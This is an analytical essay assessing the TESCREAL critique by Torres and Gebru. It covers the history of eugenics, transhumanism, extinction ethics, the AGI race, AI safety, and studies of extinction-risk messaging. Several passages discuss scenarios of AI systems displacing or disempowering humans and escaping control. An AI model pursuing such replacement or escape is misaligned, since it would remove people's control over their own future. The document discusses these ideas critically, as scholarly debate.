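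Brennan also disputes that the bundle is dangerous. Much of Torres's evidence consists of thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's claim that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a vast number of people each suffer a barely noticeable discomfort in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Brennan thinks Torres's own program would demand far greater sacrifices. In *Aeon*, Torres called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", though Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than they meant it. For most of history, only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% today, and Brennan credits technology and economic growth with much of the improvement in human life.

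Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes are harsher, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins incompatible philosophies. Their post appeared on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which combines support for human enhancement with progressive politics. Some of the ideas do conflict. The Extropians wanted free markets, not governments, to steer the future, while Bostrom has argued for keeping global surveillance as an option. But ideologies that contradict each other can still have a common origin, as Catholicism and Protestantism do. "Conspiracy theory" is also an unfair description of Torres's historical argument, which relies on public facts about who worked with whom and doesn't assume a secret plan. The accusation applies better to the way Torres treats disagreement. If a call to stop AI and a call to speed it up are both signs of the same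 worldview, Torres needs to explain what would count as evidence against the claim that people share it.

In a May 2026 Religion News Service article, the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the missing history. One such strand, older than any of the seven movements, goes back to the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI and hoped to build machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence.

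Some readers of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* objected only to the name. One asked why Torres did not say "posthumanist", and Torres answered that the word already has a completely different meaning in universities. The reader suggested adding an adjective, as in "technological posthumanism". Torres told those who consider the acronym a slur that the description "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Gebru and Torres introduced it for people they regard as racist, sexist and dangerous. This makes the word hard to use as a neutral historical term. Membership of the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 establishes a connection, but calling a member a TESCREAList adds an accusation that needs its own evidence.

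### From Galton to Bostrom

Charles Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The first wave of eugenics relied mainly on selective breeding. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have large families, for instance through the "fitter family" contests popular in the United States in the early twentieth century. "Negative" eugenics tried to stop others from having children. California sterilized about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979, and the Nazis studied its program before sterilizing more than 400,000 people.

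Selective breeding changes a population only if very many people change whether, and with whom, they have children. First-wave eugenicists therefore looked to the state, which could compel those who refused. The second wave began late in the twentieth century, when advances in genetics suggested that parents might one day choose their children's traits. Any couple could have a child with the traits they wanted in a single generation, whatever their own genes, and the state would not have to decide who could reproduce. Supporters call this "liberal" eugenics, in contrast to the older "authoritarian" kind. Torres considers transhumanism the most prominent example of liberal eugenics.

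The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres traces a line from Huxley to the Extropians and then to Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and whose papers on existential risk became founding texts of longtermism.

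The link between the Extropians and Bostrom is secure because his messages to their mailing list survive. About 30 years separate Huxley's essay from More's movement. In the Truthdig essay *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in January 2023, Torres relies partly on similar wording. Huxley looked forward to humanity "fulfilling its real destiny", and Ord wants humanity to fulfill its long-term potential. But two writers can arrive at such phrases independently. Letters, citations or memoirs showing that later transhumanists took their ideas from Huxley would be better evidence. Their use of his word makes it likely that transhumanism descends from him to some extent. Such descent is much less likely for effective altruism, which began separately.

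### What an origin can prove

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, summarizes the *First Monday* paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to the summary, the pursuit of AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics and, "as a result", the racism, classism and ableism of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build it. This sentence links two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that the ideologies descend from eugenics, and that their followers still hold eugenicists' prejudices. Torres also claims that the followers advocate eugenic aims today.

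Treating descent as proof of either of the others would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. Galton, for example, developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity. The methods have a eugenic origin, but doctors who use them to test vaccines are not thereby supporting eugenics.

An idea's origin can still sometimes be relevant evidence. If people believe something only because they trust whoever first said it, learning that this person was unreliable gives them a reason to doubt it. People can also adopt an old assumption along with an idea without noticing. First-wave eugenicists, for example, used IQ tests to decide who was unfit to have children, so one might check whether a community that prizes high IQ also treats a test score as a measure of a person's worth. Only the community's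 present beliefs and conduct can show whether it does.

*Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to the critics, tracing Torres and Gebru's language about utopia and apocalypse to theological and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If unattractive origins were enough to discredit a view, views on both sides could be discredited.

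### Attitudes and aims today

Torres's best-known evidence that the old prejudices persist is a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' email list in 1996, when he was 23. In it, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023 and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. Torres argues that someone who had given up the original claim would have denied it plainly.

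Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures" as a possible danger. If less intellectually talented people had more children, the species might slowly become less intelligent. Torres stops quoting too early, before Bostrom says that IQ scores had in fact been rising and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. Scott Alexander, an influential Rationalist blogger, similarly wrote that the effect was real but probably too slow to be "apocalyptic". Both men took seriously an idea once used to justify forced sterilization, but neither thought it called for urgent action.

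Stronger evidence comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who reported that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for having an IQ below 120 and for working on global poverty or climate change. This was only a trial, but it shows that some people with power in the movement were willing to rank others partly by IQ.

Torres acknowledges that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold these views, but claims that influential members have "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them. Toleration is much easier to show than belief. Torres's evidence for it includes MacAskill's and Ord's appearances on the podcast of Sam Harris, who had promoted the work of Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Showing that such prejudices are widespread would require a survey of members. To trace them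 to eugenics, researchers would also need to compare members with similar people outside the movements, since universities and tech companies may have the same problem. The evidence so far shows that some leading figures held or entertained these ideas, and that other Extropians objected to Bostrom's message at the time.

The claim about present aims is easier to establish for transhumanists, because many say openly that they want to improve human beings genetically. Bostrom published a paper in 2014 estimating that ten rounds of selection among embryos could raise IQ by as much as 130 points. If eugenics includes any attempt to improve people by altering heredity, this kind of transhumanism is eugenic, but the work of effective altruists who pay for bed nets is not.

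*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) stretches the term "eugenics" further, to cover people who want uploaded minds or AI systems to replace biological humans, a plan that does not involve heredity. Torres points out that earlier eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others, whereas transhumanists like Thiel want a new species to take over. One can find that prospect alarming without comparing it to eugenics. As Torres applies the word more widely, it implies less of the coercion and racism for which people condemn the first wave.

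Transhumanists defend themselves by pointing to that difference. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, condemns the coercion in earlier eugenics programs and rejects their assumptions about race and class. California officials sterilized people without their consent on the basis of prejudice and bad science, which is very different from parents choosing an embryo without the gene for a fatal disease.

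Torres replies in Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics* that advocates of each new version of eugenics have promised it would be unlike the last, and that this record justifies distrust. They also predict that in practice the new eugenics would make societies more uniform, less free and less equal. The broken promises are a good reason to demand safeguards, but a free choice is still different from a forced operation.

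Torres has better evidence in proposals that contradict the promise that enhancement would be voluntary. The philosopher Julian Savulescu once argued that biologically enhancing people's moral character should be mandatory, and some transhumanists have imagined adding "morality-boosting" chemicals to the public water supply. Enhancement could also become hard to refuse even if no law required it. If most families in a city selected embryos for higher test scores, children whose parents declined or could not afford the procedure would be at a disadvantage at school.

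## Human extinction, the race to build AGI, and AI safety

Many transhumanists hope that enhanced people or machines will surpass humans, which Torres believes would end our species. Torres's objection depends partly on what they think would be bad about human extinction in general. They developed this view in *Human Extinction* (2023) and have since applied it to the companies trying to build AGI.

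### What would be bad about extinction

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Some people fear a painful death but not nonexistence, while others fear both.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, explains why this matters with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The thought experiment compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one 80 million more. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the larger one prevents all future lives. Carl Sagan estimated that 500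 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years. If losing each of those lives were as bad as a death today, the loss would be more than 60,000 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

Torres calls positions like Parfit's "further-loss views". Total utilitarians hold such views, and so does someone who would mainly regret the end of art or science. Torres contrasts these with "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the extinction that followed, whereas the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought such a universal refusal would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

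Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. They do not promote extinction, and they think almost any likely route to it would be horrific. Billions would die, and people who knew they were the last would suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not. But Torres sees nothing inherently bad in a voluntary, nonviolent extinction.

Even voluntary extinction would be hard to bring about without harm. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to grow food or staff hospitals, and an equivalence theorist must count that suffering too. More fundamentally, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Someone who spends their life on cancer research would probably lose heart on learning that there would soon be no patients, even if nobody had been forced to remain childless. Torres has some sympathy with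 further-loss views of this kind.

They also have some sympathy with the opposite view, that the world would be better without us. According to the publisher's description of *Human Extinction*, the outcome "might be, on balance, good", although extinction would be very bad in most circumstances. Torres gives suffering more weight than happiness and thinks the world contains a terrible amount of suffering. This brings them closer to the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that being born is always a harm and that we should stop having children, though Torres rejects that conclusion.

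### Is Silicon Valley "pro-extinctionist"?

Most people take "human extinction" to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. But Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants with a moral status comparable to ours, even nonbiological ones. On these definitions, our species could disappear without human extinction if suitable successors took over. Torres is right that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want very different futures.

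Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the view that our species should die out, including through replacement by posthumans or AI. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) describes a dispute among people they consider pro-extinctionists. AI successionists would let autonomous machines displace us, while others want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Some people want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers coexistence totally implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume.

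Torres's fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and someone who rejects it can want posthumans without wanting our extinction. If coexistence failed, its supporters would have made a catastrophic mistake, but they would not have been pro-extinctionists. Posthumans might also keep things that were not useful to them. People protect elephants that trample their crops, though they have also wiped out many other species without meaning to.

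A few people defend replacement openly, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller in "In defense of artificial replacement" (*Bioethics*, 2017). The better-known figures Torres quotes are less explicit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people must merge with machines to survive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that uploading might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Both statements are about enhancement, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Yudkowsky comes closer to defending replacement. By Torres's account, he has wondered whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and has compared preserving biological humans in a posthuman world to choosing to have a disabled child. That would be a moral reason for having no more biological humans, although wondering about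 a conclusion is not the same as advocating it.

The most widely discussed example is an October 5, 2026 post by Elon Musk, reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, hands control to the operating system and then has nothing more to do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. In November, Torres attributed to Musk the claim that humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader, but those words come from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's reaction to the post. Musk apparently judges humanity's success by what its machines go on to do, which is disturbing, but he did not say that people should die out.

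Torres also counts Scott Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He helped develop "Plan A", a scenario in which people solve the alignment problem and then hand power to trustworthy AI systems. Other critics described this as a plan for human disempowerment, which is more accurate because humans could give up power without going extinct.

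On Torres's equivalence view, the end of biological humanity would not be bad if everyone freely chose to upload their minds or have posthuman children, and nobody suffered. Torres must therefore object mainly to how a replacement would come about, and here they have a strong case. They believe that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence to take over, and that a tiny community is building it anyway. Torres cites no poll to support the claim about public opinion, but the people building superintelligence have not asked for the world's consent.

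### Why companies are trying to build AGI

In their encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres argues that the race to build AGI began as an attempt to realize utopia. If a superintelligent machine can solve any problem, people can use it to design paradise, which will probably remain out of reach without such a machine. Torres adds that profit has become a significant motive since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but says that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement.

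The founders' biographies provide some support. Torres quotes a November 2026 *New York Times* profile of Amodei, which reported that in 2007, long before AI was a profitable business, Amodei was enthusiastically discussing Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with a friend. Such beliefs help explain why a few people devoted themselves to AGI when most investors and many AI researchers thought it was a fantasy.

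They explain less about the size of the race today. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into AI companies because they expect to make money or fear losing it to competitors. Investors would still have those reasons if everyone who hoped for a posthuman future left the industry. Meta came to AI from social media, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, so "every major company" is an exaggeration. The scientific ambition behind the Dartmouth meeting also predates the movement.

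Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not share the TESCREAL ideologies, but argue that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, includes them among skeptics who risk treating what they criticize as more uniform than it is. The evidence supports the narrower claim that these ideas influenced some of the people who started the race, which does not mean that discrediting the ideas would stop it.

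### Can anyone test a system that is meant to do everything?

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument against AGI that does not depend on anyone's motives. It starts from how engineers establish that an ordinary product is safe. Someone who builds a program to find pneumonia in chest X-rays knows what it is for, so they can collect X-rays from the kinds of patients it will be used on, compare its answers with doctors' diagnoses, and count the cases it misses. If it works badly for children, they can tell hospitals to use it only for adults.

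AGI has no defined purpose. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes competing definitions, including OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tester cannot work out from such a definition which tasks to try, under what conditions, or how many failures are too many. Gebru and Torres therefore call AGI "unscoped". They argue that nobody can design appropriate tests for it, and that trying to build it is inherently unsafe. They extend the argument to existing chatbots, which companies promote as steps toward AGI. The same chatbot may give one person a recipe and another legal advice, and its makers often cannot document everything in its enormous training data. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

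The argument is convincing against anyone who claims that a general system is safe for every use, but it does not show that testing is useless. Developers can look for particular dangers without listing every benefit, for example by checking whether a model helps novices make a pathogen. A hospital can test a general model on X-rays just as it would test a specialized one. But neither test shows what the model will do in situations nobody thought to try, and that gap becomes more serious when companies let AI systems act with little supervision.

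A system with a narrow purpose can still be unsafe. A program that designs nerve agents has a clear scope, and engineers could test it thoroughly. Developers therefore need to ask whether a task is worth doing as well as whether they have defined it. Some people who fear extinction from AI still support the proposal to prefer specialized tools. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, wants developers to build "tool AI" instead of AGI.

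### Doomers, accelerationists and AI safety

Torres has little sympathy for either side in the best-known debate about AGI. "Doomers" think that superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless its developers slow down or stop. "Accelerationists" want to build it as fast as possible. Torres thinks both sides share the vision of a posthuman future and disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to get there. Gebru and Torres likewise call the utopia and the apocalypse that people expect from AGI "two sides of the same coin".

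In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) extends this criticism to the whole field of AI safety. They write that its ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", are "broadly pro-extinctionist", though they add that this needs an important qualification. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up entire lines of research into genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because they were too dangerous. Torres argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this because there would be no posthuman utopia without these technologies. They looked for a way to build superintelligence without disaster, which became the "alignment problem".

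For Torres, an aligned superintelligence is one that does not cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of the posthuman utopia. Torres concludes that such a machine would have to bring about the utopia, and that this would almost certainly end our species.

The conclusion does not follow, even if one accepts Torres's definition of existential catastrophe. A machine can avoid ruining a possible future without bringing it about, just as a doctor can save a child's life without deciding the child's career. Most work on alignment also has more modest aims, such as stopping a chatbot from deceiving its users, which does not require a view about posthumans. Torres's argument is more plausible as an account of what some of the field's founders hoped for, since Yudkowsky wrote of a "glorious transhumanist future".

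People can also fear extinction without accepting longtermism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which an equivalence theorist has strong reason to prevent. Torres has doubted the usual arguments that AI will escape control and kill everyone, but this is a disagreement about how likely the disaster is.

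The family dispute between Yudkowsky and the accelerationists is also serious. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, as does Torres. Yudkowsky and Torres might disagree if someone later showed how to build it safely, since Yudkowsky hopes for a posthuman future and Torres does not. But on whether to impose a moratorium now, Yudkowsky is much closer to Torres than to the accelerationists.

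### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gebru and Torres argue that companies benefit from warnings about extinction because presenting AGI as a safety problem lets them call themselves protectors of humanity while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm those products do. Many other critics believe such warnings draw attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) described the threat of apocalypse as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation.

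Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

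The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
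| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop in perceived impact, from the May experiment, fits the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The only effect in the table that passed the threshold was the increase of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction. In every group in June, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

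These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about present harms. They do not show what years of such coverage would do, or whether it changes how legislators spend their time and foundations spend their money. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study whether companies use the language of safety to escape responsibility, which is Gebru and Torres's main complaint. To test that, researchers would have to examine lobbying records, budgets and laws.

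Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilization. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health, so even campaigners who mainly fear extinction might do better to talk about those topics.
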